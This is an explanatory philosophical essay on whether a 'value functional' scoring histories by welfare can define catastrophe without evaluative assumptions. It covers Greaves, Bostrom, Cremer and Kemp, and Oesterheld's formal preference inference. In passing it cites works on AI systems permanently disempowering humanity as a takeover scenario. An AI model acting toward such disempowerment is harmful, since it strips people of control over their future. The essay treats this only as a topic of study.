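# Value functionals: can an observer's welfare be defined without evaluative assumptions?

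## What a value functional is

When we call an event a catastrophe, we describe it and also judge it to be bad. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an event and still disagree on whether it was a catastrophe. Suppose that everyone on Earth freely decides to have no children, and the last people die in comfort about a century later. One person calls this the worst thing that could happen, because so many good lives will never be lived. Another says it harms no one, because nobody suffered or lost anything they wanted. More information about births, deaths and feelings would not settle their disagreement, because neither of them has a fact wrong.

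Laypeople also disagree about whether human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 436 Americans and 143 Chinese respondents, in three surveys, whether it would be bad if humans went extinct within a hundred years. In each survey, between 66 and 70 per cent thought it would be bad, 6.5 to 9 per cent good, and 21 to 27 per cent neither. These figures may overstate how far values alone divide people, since about half the respondents imagined a sudden end and half a gradual one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, traces much of the philosophical dispute to disagreements about value that remain even when the facts are fixed. If the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is naturally an enormous loss. It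 is much less clear what follows if an outcome can be bad only by being bad for some particular person. Those who give relieving suffering strong priority over increasing happiness may not find extinction bad.

A precise definition of catastrophe therefore seems to need a value functional, which is a rule that scores the ways the world could go by how well some class of beings fares in them. It is hard to say where such a rule could come from, and whether anyone can state one without an evaluative assumption, a premise about what is good or bad, for someone or overall.

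### Histories and the rules that score them

A world state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and a history is a sequence of world states over time. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) defines both exactly, using a generalised kind of cellular automaton. This is a model world made of cells that can each take a finite number of values, and a rule determines the pattern of all the cells at each step from the pattern at the previous one. A world state assigns a value to every cell, and a history assigns a world state to every time step. A world of two lamps, each on or off, has four world states and, over three moments, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 conceivable histories. A value functional for that world would give each of the 64 histories a number, or at least rank them, according to how well the beings in question fare. In mathematics, a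 functional is a function that takes another function as its input, and the name applies here because a history is a function from times to world states.

A value functional scores whole histories, not single moments, because how well a life goes may depend on the order of events. Some philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry hold that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the good and bad moments add up to the same amount. Desires can also span time, since a wish formed on Monday may concern what happens on Friday. Some formal work uses a simpler rule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the preferences of an artificial agent's designer. These preferences give each state s a reward r(s), and the value of a history is the sum r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …, where 0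 ≤ γ < 1, so later states count for less. This sum is a value functional, but it can add nothing for improvement unless the states carry some record of what came before.

"Value functional" is not an established term in ethics. Philosophers more often speak of an axiology, a ranking of outcomes from better to worse that may take into account beauty or justice as well as welfare. A value functional also differs from the economist Amartya Sen's "social welfare functional". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry, each individual i has a welfare function Wᵢ, which assigns a number to every alternative open to society. A list of these functions, one for each individual, is a profile, and a social welfare functional maps each profile to a single social ranking of the alternatives. Its input is therefore a set of existing welfare measurements, whereas a value functional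 takes a history in which neither the individuals nor their welfare levels have been specified.

Sen was responding to an impossibility result by Kenneth Arrow. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that Arrow studied rules that use only each individual's ranking of the alternatives, and proved that no such rule meets four apparently mild conditions. Sen let the rule use numbers instead of rankings alone, which allows comparisons of welfare between people. Sen (1999) reports that the impossibility disappears with such comparisons, but then asks what should be compared, because the same formal methods apply equally well to pleasures, resources or opportunities. Defining a value functional also requires choosing what to compare.

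### Four choices

Anyone who builds a value functional and uses it to identify catastrophes has to choose which beings count, what each one's welfare is in a given history, how to combine those welfares into one value, and how large a loss is catastrophic.

*Which beings count.* Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the being who lives it, and a welfare subject is a being that has a welfare. An observer is any being with a point of view on the world, whatever its species or material. Some welfare subjects may not be observers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for the idea that a plant's life can go well for the plant, and few people would say a plant has a point of view. Existing proposals differ widely on which beings to include. Marklund and colleagues consult only the designer's preferences. Greaves holds that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another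 species need not be a catastrophe if the successors are also intelligent and sentient. Oesterheld includes the most, summing over every finite pattern in a grid of cells at every time step, because nothing in the grid marks some patterns as agents. For each pattern, he infers how likely it is to have any given utility function (a numerical representation of what a being prefers). He relies on this inference to give meaningless patterns a constant utility function, which doesn't affect any comparison.

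Philosophers have usually sorted theories of welfare into three groups since Derek Parfit did so in a 1984 appendix. Hedonism holds that a being's welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that it consists in the satisfaction of the being's desires. Some versions count only present desires, while others count the desires of a whole life. Objective list theories name goods, such as knowledge or friendship, that do not consist merely in pleasure or in getting what one wants. Perfectionism, an influential theory of this kind, holds that things are good for a being because they perfect its nature, for instance by using its characteristic capacities. The division is contested, and some theories combine elements from more than one group.

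An aggregation rule turns the welfare of many beings into one value. Total utilitarianism takes the value of a world to be the sum of the welfare of every welfare subject in it (Tarsney and Thomas 2024, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*). Tarsney and Thomas call such a view additive because each being's contribution is independent of the others. Average utilitarianism divides the sum by the number of beings. It is not additive, because adding a being with a moderately good life raises the average in a miserable population and lowers it in a flourishing one. Under other rules, the value depends only on the welfare of the worst-off being. Which rules make sense depends on which comparisons of welfare make sense. Roberts notes that a rule about the worst-off needs only comparisons of levels ("she is better off than he is"), while a utilitarian sum needs comparisons of gains and losses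 ("she gains more than he loses").

Marklund and colleagues observe that a robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse but hardly causes a catastrophe. A definition of catastrophe therefore needs a history to compare with and a measure of how far value has fallen. Marklund and colleagues compare the actual value with the value that would have come about if nobody had deployed the agent. To measure the fall, they add a second reference value, that of a very simply described course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far the actual value has dropped from the first reference value towards the second. Greaves, who writes about catastrophe for the whole future of humanity, requires the loss of "a large fraction" of that future's expected value, and suggests that 90 per cent or 50 per cent would both be reasonable.

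Let w₁(h), …, wₙ(h) be the welfares of the n beings that count in a history h, and let A be the aggregation rule. The value of the history is then V(h) = A(w₁(h), …, wₙ(h)). Let h₀ be the comparison history and α the fraction that marks a catastrophic loss. Then h is a catastrophe when V(h₀) − V(h) is at least α·V(h₀). Only the first three choices go into V. The fourth, α together with h₀, determines which histories count as catastrophes given their values.

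### Neutral and non-arbitrary

People who call a definition of catastrophe "subjective" may mean that it relies on somebody's values, or that its author could just as well have chosen another. A neutral definition avoids the first complaint because it uses no evaluative assumptions, either openly or in the choices behind it. The second complaint is that the choice of definition is arbitrary, meaning that the reasons for it are no better than the reasons for its rivals.

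A definition can be arbitrary without being evaluative, and vice versa. The choice between measuring length in centimetres and in inches is arbitrary, but it does not depend on anyone's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison for welfare. Multiplying everybody's welfare by ten preserves the proportions, and the two sets of numbers may be the same information on different scales. The choice between scoring welfare out of 10 and out of 100 can therefore be both arbitrary and neutral. In contrast, the judgement that agony is bad for the being who suffers it is clearly evaluative, so a definition that depends on it is not neutral. Yet the judgement is not arbitrary, since there is every reason to prefer it to the judgement that agony is good for the sufferer.

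The two standards suit different purposes. A scientist who wants to measure catastrophes while leaving ethics to others needs a neutral definition. People who only want a definition that none of them can dismiss as a whim may accept a non-arbitrary one, even if it relies on values. Neutrality is also demanding, because it applies to the reasons for a definition as well as its wording. Greaves calls a definition "purely descriptive" if it uses no evaluative concepts. "The death of half the population" would qualify, but it would not be neutral if its author had chosen those words because that outcome is terrible.

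A choice may also be both arbitrary and evaluative, and the fraction α is a plausible example. Greaves accepts that its value is "somewhat vague or arbitrary", and thinks this desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague or arbitrary in the same way. But raising α from 50 to 90 per cent means judging that some very large losses are not bad enough to count as existential catastrophes, which is more than a change of units.

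### Four histories

A small example shows how much depends on the choices. We give each of 100 beings three welfare scores from 0 to 10, one for each theory. The scores measure its pleasure, the satisfaction of its desires and the use of its capacities, which stands in for objective lists in general. We also stipulate that extinction scores 0, which matters because "half the value" is meaningless without a fixed zero. We call a loss of at least half the value of the status quo a catastrophe.

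| History | Number of beings | Pleasure | Present desires | Earlier desires | Use of capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 100 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Halved | 50 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sedated | 100 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Oppressed | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each score sums up one being's whole life. Desires get two columns because the beings in Sedated no longer want what they used to want. In the other histories their desires have stayed the same, so the two columns agree.

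Whether Halved is a catastrophe depends on the aggregation rule. The case is like a milder version of a scenario that Greaves lists, in which climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Nobody's life is worse, but only half as many beings live. Total welfare falls from 600 to 300, exactly half, so Halved is a catastrophe by total welfare on every measure. Average welfare stays at 6, so by that rule nothing has been lost. The same is true under a rule based on the welfare of the worst-off being. People who use the total and people who use the average agree that there are fifty fewer beings, and disagree only about whether a life that never takes place is a loss.

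In Sedated, whether welfare rises or falls depends on the theory of welfare. A drug in the water supply keeps everyone in bliss and takes away every ambition the bliss does not satisfy. Total welfare rises from 600 to 900 if it is measured by pleasure or by the satisfaction of present desires. It falls to 200 if it is measured by the desires the beings had before the drug, and to 100 if it is measured by the use of their capacities. Using average instead of total welfare makes no difference, because the number of beings does not change. If present and earlier desires had equal weight, each being's welfare would fall only slightly, from 6 to 5.5.

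Sen describes real people in a related position. A destitute person or a subjugated housewife may come to terms with deprivation, take pleasure in small achievements and limit her desires to what is feasible. Sen argues that she is still deprived after she adjusts, and a measure of pleasure or desire can miss this. That is a reason to distrust the first two columns for Sedated, but it does not prove them wrong. The sedated beings have nearly everything they now want, rather than making the best of hardship, so a defender of pleasure or present desires can question whether anyone has been deprived.

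Oppressed is a catastrophe on every measure, because each being drops from 6 to 1 and both the total and the average fall by five sixths. Greaves describes a similar case in which a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people at very low welfare.

So far only the original population has counted. Suppose 200 animals of another species share its world, and each scores 1 in the status quo but 4 in Halved, because it has more room. If the animals count too, the total is 600 + 200 = 800 in the status quo and 300 + 800 = 1,100 in Halved. Halved is then a gain by the same rule that had made it a catastrophe. Greaves reports that some philosophers reason this way about humanity, and hold that its early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other species.

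The verdicts also depend on α. With the original hundred beings and a threshold of 60 per cent, Halved is no longer a catastrophe on any measure, while Sedated still is by earlier desires and by capacities. At 90 per cent, the stricter of the two figures Greaves mentions, none of the three histories qualifies, not even Oppressed, which loses about 83 per cent.

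## Whether catastrophe can be defined without saying what is good

If we could define catastrophe by facts alone, we would not need a value functional. Greaves gives two reasons to want such a definition, and credits Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord with suggesting that it might have advantages. It might make catastrophes easier to discuss in some scientific settings that discourage explicitly evaluative concepts. People who disagree about values could also apply the same test to an event and get the same answer.

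### Deaths and damage

The simplest factual test is a count of deaths or losses. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, count a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic losses, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe, even if some region escapes unharmed. They exclude a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, and see no need yet for a precise cut-off between the two levels. Their historical examples include the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and the two world wars. A historian can check whether an event killed more than 10 million people without settling any question of ethics.

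However, deaths and dollars do not capture everything that concerns Bostrom and Cirkovic. They loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and list worldwide tyranny as a candidate. A tyranny could kill few people and keep the economy growing, like the history Oppressed in the earlier example, where all hundred beings survive. Bostrom and Cirkovic also note that, according to many theories of value, some conditions are worse than death, such as permanent and extreme slavery, and a count of deaths would miss these. Counts of deaths and dollars are therefore better read as signs of damage to well-being than as a definition of it.

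The choice of figures can also involve values. Treating 10 million deaths and $10 trillion as alternative thresholds means accepting that a purely economic loss can be enough, and deciding how large it must be to rank alongside the deaths. Other researchers set the number of deaths much higher. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, give the loss of 10 per cent of human lives as an example of the usual kind of threshold. That is more than 800 million people today, over eighty times as many as 10 million. The deaths themselves don't show which threshold is right. Choosing one is neutral if the reason is that records are better above it, but evaluative if the reason is that smaller losses don't seem terrible enough.

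### Extinction

Extinction seems a less arbitrary threshold for catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) call it "a natural division" in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, and the step from a few survivors to none is indeed a change in kind as well as degree.

Greaves starts by defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, then amends the definition until it fits the cases that worry people. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so she requires the extinction to be premature. To allow for successor species, she refers to intelligent, sentient life instead of *Homo sapiens*. Our descendants might flourish on other planets after Earth became uninhabitable, but an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of ours, so she specifies life that originated on Earth, wherever it lives. An existential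 catastrophe would then be the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

Greaves classes this definition as purely descriptive. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives the word "premature" a factual meaning rather than an evaluative one. Extinction is premature if it happens before technological maturity, the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. People who disagree about whether a voluntary, childless end to humanity would be bad can still agree that it would be premature extinction. Bostrom accepts that this makes "existential catastrophe" a technical term, and that such events are not bad by definition. One could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

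Greaves's definition is purely descriptive but not neutral, because all her amendments depend on values. She specifies intelligence and sentience because she thinks they make humans morally special, and she drops the reference to Earth because location has no intrinsic moral importance. The extinction of a beetle species is just as natural a division, but nobody proposes defining existential catastrophe by it.

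The same is true of permanent stagnation, Bostrom's term for a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom calls both this and extinction "purely descriptive". Cremer and Kemp object that, by this standard, a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Bostrom cares about technological maturity because a mature civilisation could create great value, for instance in astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. People who don't think those extra lives matter have little reason to make technological maturity the threshold for avoiding catastrophe.

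### Several endpoints without a common scale

Defining catastrophe as extinction also leaves out some of the worst cases. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of rebellion or escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime had done most of the damage long before. One remedy is to include several kinds of event in the definition.

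*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines an existential catastrophe as the world reaching at least one of three endpoints. In human extinction, no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent human disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. The paper describes a state of the world with three entries, for biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. The entries need not share a scale, and together they do not measure how severe a catastrophe is.

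This approach can sort histories into catastrophes and non-catastrophes without ranking them, so it does not need a value functional. But it cannot compare the endpoints. Suppose a government can prevent either a collapse that leaves a few thousand free people in permanent poverty or a takeover that leaves billions of comfortable people with no say in their future, but not both. The three entries describe both outcomes but do not show which is worse.

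Removing the common scale still leaves some value judgements in place. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for collapse, so an assessor has to choose which functions of civilisation matter and how much restoration would be enough. For disempowerment, they acknowledge that the assessor must make normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented. They classify even extinction as existential only because they assume it would also end humanity's future prospects, and they accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification.

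### Definitions that leave value open

Other definitions mention value explicitly. Bostrom's full definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" lets him include futures in which humanity reaches technological maturity but wastes it, such as one in which machines that are not conscious replace us and build a rich civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy. Bostrom acknowledges that classifying such a future requires a value judgement. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

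Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. By "value" they mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". In effect, they leave the choice of value functional to whoever uses the definition.

In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter objected that the report's definition of existential catastrophe was too subjective because expected value is "all in the eye of the beholder". If Christianity were irrefutably shown to be a hoax, the commenter argued, Christians could call the discovery an existential catastrophe. The reply on behalf of the report was that value is "deliberately subjective".

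Defining a catastrophe as the loss of most expected value requires no evaluative assumption if we specify whose values we are using. "By this person's values, the event would destroy most expected value" is a claim about a person and an event. Someone who rejects those values can still check it, just as an atheist can work out what a religion forbids. But the claim doesn't establish whether the event really is a catastrophe, and which events count as catastrophes depends on the values used. The definition also doesn't suit all values. A person who thinks the loss of a culture cannot be weighed against the loss of lives has no single measure of value by which to judge whether most of it would be lost.

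Cremer and Kemp worry that authors supply their own view of what is good without saying so. *The Precipice* leaves "potential" undefined, but they point out that its last chapter admiringly describes expansion into space, and that the book treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They doubt that people who value virtue, freedom or equality would find such a life abhorrent. In their view, Bostrom's explicit commitments at least let readers see what they are being asked to accept.

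### Greaves on value, expected value and potential

Greaves develops the evaluative approach in most detail. She first considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. To give "fraction" a meaning, she equates the value of that future with what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. In the notation used earlier, let h₀ be the history without the event, and let x be the one in which humanity goes extinct in this way. The event is a catastrophe if

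V(h₀) − V(h) > α·(V(h₀) − V(x)).

Both sides are differences, so the test does not depend on where the scale has its zero, which the earlier example had to stipulate. Adding 1,000 to every total in that example raises the status quo from 600 to 1,600, the halved population from 300 to 1,300 and extinction from 0 to 1,000. The loss then falls from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent of the status quo's score, although only the labels have changed, but it remains 50 per cent of the gap between the status quo and extinction (300 out of 600).

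The benchmark works only if extinction would be very bad. Suppose that extinction would raise total value by 200, because of the harm humans do to other species, and that α is one half. The right-hand side is then −100. An event that improves the world by 50 has a loss of −50, which is greater than −100, so the formula classes the improvement as a catastrophe. Greaves accepts that people who don't think extinction is very bad need a different benchmark, and leaves open what it should be. If their reason is the harm to animals, she suggests a benchmark based only on the intrinsic value of human lives. The form of the definition therefore assumes something about what is bad, even before anyone specifies the value functional.

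#### Expected value

A definition based on actual value can also count a trivial act as an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help somebody across the road, and this slightly changes when various people meet and have children. A century later, a person who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping somebody across the road was then an existential catastrophe, because it led to an enormous loss of value. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", though not clearly wrong. We could avoid it by counting only the harm within the event, but then extinction would no longer qualify on the intended grounds, since most of the loss lies in the long future that never happens. Greaves prefers to replace value with expected value. Nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship, so helping someone across the road makes no real difference to expected value.

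Expected value depends on probabilities, and Greaves illustrates the difficulty this creates with the example of a secret dictatorship. A regime takes permanent control of the world, but the public does not know this and still hopes to overthrow it. The public later discovers the truth. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only revealed it.

The definition can wrongly count a discovery as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a future in which people regain their freedom is worth 100, and permanent dictatorship and extinction are both worth 0. The public's evidence makes it 10 per cent likely that the dictatorship is permanent, so expected value is 90. People then discover that it is permanent. If we update the probabilities on this discovery, expected value falls to 0, which makes the discovery an existential catastrophe. Greaves instead uses an operation called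 counterfactual imaging, which tracks what the discovery would cause. Learning that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the probability stays at 10 per cent and expected value stays at 90.

Greaves therefore prefers to define catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value here uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, and "brings about" has this causal sense. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the same problem by using objective probabilities. These refinements concern evidence and causation, and people would need them even if they agreed completely about what is good.

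#### Potential

"Potential" sounds more factual than "value" because it seems to refer to what humanity is able to do. Greaves tests this with a dictatorship that will probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, the takeover has not reduced it, because the dictatorship could still be overthrown. With the same numbers as before, potential is still 100, while expected value has dropped to 1. Yet the concept of catastrophe should include this kind of event. On a strict reading of "possible", even extinction might not reduce potential, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity.

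Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This definition excludes permanent dictatorships by assumption, yet they are a concern because people may not act in the best way. The remaining option is to equate potential with expected value itself, and Greaves concludes that definitions of catastrophe based on potential and on expected value are then equivalent. Potential therefore depends on a value functional, even though the word appears factual.

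Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a similar case and accept the odd result that if the slight hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe. In the example, the takeover removes 99 points of expected value and the end of hope removes only 1, but that point was all that remained.

### Who chooses the description

Greaves first objects that purely descriptive definitions are too narrow. A definition based on premature extinction leaves out a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, or a permanently smaller population like the one in Halved. This is a problem for using extinction alone, but not for descriptive definitions in general, since an author can add more events to the list.

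Her other argument applies to any such list. An author who writes one replaces evaluative words with descriptive ones, relying on her own beliefs about facts and values to judge which descriptions pick out the important cases. Greaves's example is a requirement that the loss be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them all their lives, after which everything returns to normal. With enough victims, this would reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but the loss would not be permanent. Greaves is willing to leave this case out, despite its severity, because it is unrealistic. If it became realistic, people would need their values to see that the definition had to change.

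This argument shows that a descriptive definition isn't neutral, but people with different values can still use one. A speed limit reflects a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, yet a driver who thinks the limit absurd can read the same speedometer as everyone else. In the same way, people who would never have chosen to measure premature extinction can still help estimate its probability.

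Greaves doubts that this is much of an advantage. She argues that when people disagree about value, either they agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad those events are, or they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and disagree about which events qualify. She thinks neither kind of disagreement is clearly better for useful discussion.

For forecasting, though, the first arrangement seems better. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 10 per cent chance of voluntary extinction and a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and that the two cannot both happen. Both will give 10 per cent as the probability of extinction. If "existential catastrophe" means a terrible loss of value, a forecaster who thinks both outcomes terrible will put its probability at 15 per cent, while one who objects only to tyranny will say 5 per cent. They will seem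 to disagree about the future, although they disagree only about ethics. Cremer and Kemp report a related confusion in the media, which have repeatedly presented Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

A descriptive definition is less helpful to people deciding what to prevent, because they still have to ask how bad the event would be. A single argument can describe an event and evaluate it in separate premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) does this with six premises about artificial intelligence. The fourth includes a threshold of more than $1 trillion of damage, and the fifth is that AI systems permanently disempower roughly all of humanity. Only the sixth states that this would be an existential catastrophe, so a reader can accept the first five and reject the last. Greaves recommends something similar for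 science, which would keep the evaluative concept but use it to prompt separate, less value-laden studies of particular events.

### Separating the study of risk from ethics

The word "risk" raises the same problem as "catastrophe". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that the concept of risk is both fact-laden and value-laden. It is a fact that landmines tend to maim people who step on them, but anyone who calls this a risk is also judging that losing a leg is undesirable. Bostrom likewise holds that whether we regard something as risky depends on an evaluation.

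Bostrom adds that uncertainty about values can create a risk even when the facts are known. He imagines an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant consequences for humans or any other being that matters morally. We may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, and more research on ecosystems would not tell us. If we are sure the event would not be good but unsure whether it would be bad, we have a reason to prefer that it not happen.

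Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields. Extinction ethics would ask how good or bad human extinction is, and what they call existential ethics would compare different forms of society and different futures. The study of catastrophic risks would examine the causes and probabilities of global catastrophes, and the study of extinction risks would examine what makes extinction more likely. They think the last two can be studied scientifically without first answering the ethical questions. Separating the science from the ethics is easiest for extinction, since most people would agree that we should avoid it, even if they disagree about why.

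The other outcomes are harder to define without saying what is good. Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and only then reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot know whether we have reached safety until we know what we are trying to protect. Even aiming to keep good options open requires some view of which futures are dystopias.

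Cremer and Kemp also concede that risk analysis will always be at least partly value-laden, and that judging whether a preventive measure is proportionate requires some ethical debate. They mention Bostrom's discussion of extreme, ubiquitous surveillance to protect against existential threats, and warn that an authoritarian state could co-opt such a system. If the system would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raise the chance of permanent tyranny by two, scientists could establish both figures without any ethics, but deciding whether to build it would still require comparing how bad the two outcomes are.

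## The view that a being's own preferences define its welfare

One way to keep the values of the person defining welfare out of the definition is to use the values of the beings in question, as desire theories of welfare do. That person then has to find out what each being wants, but doesn't have to decide whether knowledge, comfort or freedom is good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) illustrates the idea with a universe that contains only two beings. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy's preference is twice as strong, it gets twice the weight, and it is better that no towers go up.

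Economists adopted the view early. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) attributes this partly to their need for something measurable. In 1920, A. C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he used desires, expressed in money, only to measure it. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated preference satisfaction as welfare itself. One of them, John Harsanyi, wrote that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

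Heathwood also gives a philosophical argument for the view. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that leave her unimpressed and will never interest her. Nearly everyone wants goods such as friendship and knowledge, which may be why these goods seem to benefit everyone. If a rare person truly has no interest in friendship, it is at least as plausible that friendship does that person no good as that it does some.

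### Finding preferences in a physical world

Formal work in economics usually begins with a list of people and a utility function for each. Oesterheld has to work out both from the physical facts, because in a physical world brains obey the same laws as everything else.

In his cellular automaton, an object is represented by a structure, which is an assignment of values to a finite set of cells, such as a particular pattern on nine neighbouring cells. A utility function u assigns a number to each complete history h, so a preference can concern any part of the world at any time.

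To find out what a very odd organism wants, Oesterheld suggests, we might put it in different environments and see what it brings about. This test can mislead us in two ways. Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases around almost everything, so its increase around the organism does not show that the organism wants disorder. We could also invent a goal that fits any object perfectly, such as the goal that a certain stone should lie exactly where it lies. Oesterheld deals with both problems by using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If s is a structure that exists at a given time step, then

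P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).

The prior, P(u), is the plausibility of u as a goal before anyone looks at the structure. The likelihood, P(s | u), is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose to have s exist at that time. P(s) is the sum of P(s | u) · P(u) over all utility functions. The posterior, P(u | s), is the probability that u is the structure's goal.

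The goal of increasing entropy gets a low posterior because so many structures would achieve it equally well. The likelihoods of all the structures that could occupy the same cells add up to 1, so each gets only a small share. The goal invented for the stone may have a high likelihood, but it is so specific that its prior is tiny.

Oesterheld accepts that a physical object has no "true intentions" beyond its physical make-up. He treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "an entity that wanted to maximise u chose this structure", although no agent actually chose it. He adapts the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with goals. Oesterheld reverses this and infers the goals from the system.

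The welfare of a structure s in a history h is the sum of all possible utilities, each weighted by its posterior:

W(s, h) = Σᵤ P(u | s) · u(h).

The value of the history is the sum of this welfare over every time step i and every structure s that exists at that step:

V(h) = Σᵢ Σₛ W(s, h).

This is a complete value functional. A being that lasts for 1,000 time steps contributes 1,000 terms, one for each step.

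### How much depends on the prior

Suppose a structure gives off heat whenever the cells around it are cold. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only two possible goals. One is to keep this region warm, and the other is a constant utility function, which gives every history the same number and so amounts to not caring what happens. The priors are 0.1 for warmth and 0.9 for the constant. An agent who wanted warmth would choose this structure with probability 0.2, and an agent who didn't care would choose it with probability 0.01. The posterior for warmth is then

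0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.02 / 0.029 ≈ 0.69.

If the prior for warmth is 0.01 instead, and the constant's is 0.99, the posterior is 0.002 / 0.0119 ≈ 0.17.

The structure and its behaviour are the same in both calculations, but its welfare differs. Suppose a warm history is worth 10 and a cold one 0 by the first goal, and the constant is always 0. Warming the region then raises the structure's welfare by 6.9 with the first prior and by 1.7 with the second. If warming it also lowers another being's welfare by 3, it makes the world better with the first prior and worse with the second.

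In most uses of Bayes' theorem, a badly chosen prior matters less as evidence comes in, because the evidence favours some true answer. Here the structure is the only evidence, and Oesterheld says there is no true goal behind it to discover. The prior is therefore part of the definition of welfare. He calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and says that his version of utilitarianism depends on which ones we choose.

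Oesterheld suggests a standard choice, Solomonoff's prior, which makes a goal less probable the more symbols it takes to describe in some programming language. This prior doesn't depend on which goals are good, and Oesterheld says that a prior need not exclude "evil" or "banal" ones. But the number of symbols depends on the language. The heater's goal, for example, takes fewer symbols to describe in a language with a single command for warmth than in one without it. The choice of language may be neutral and still be arbitrary, and unlike the choice between centimetres and inches, it can change which of two histories is better.

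The likelihood raises a different problem because it depends on what a rational agent would choose, and philosophers disagree about that. Causal decision theorists hold that a rational agent picks the act that would cause the best results, while evidential decision theorists hold that it picks the act that would be the best evidence of good results. Oesterheld concedes that fully defining the likelihood seems to require resolving this dispute.

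Oesterheld also concedes that nobody can calculate V. It contains sums over all structures and all possible utility functions, and it uses Solomonoff's prior, which no program could compute exactly even with unlimited time. Applying V to the real world would also require complete information about every particle and a translation of the formula into actual physics. Some of the infinite sums may have no finite value, or a value that depends on the order of the terms. As a partial remedy, he suggests comparing two histories by subtracting one from the other term by term and checking whether the differences add up to more than zero.

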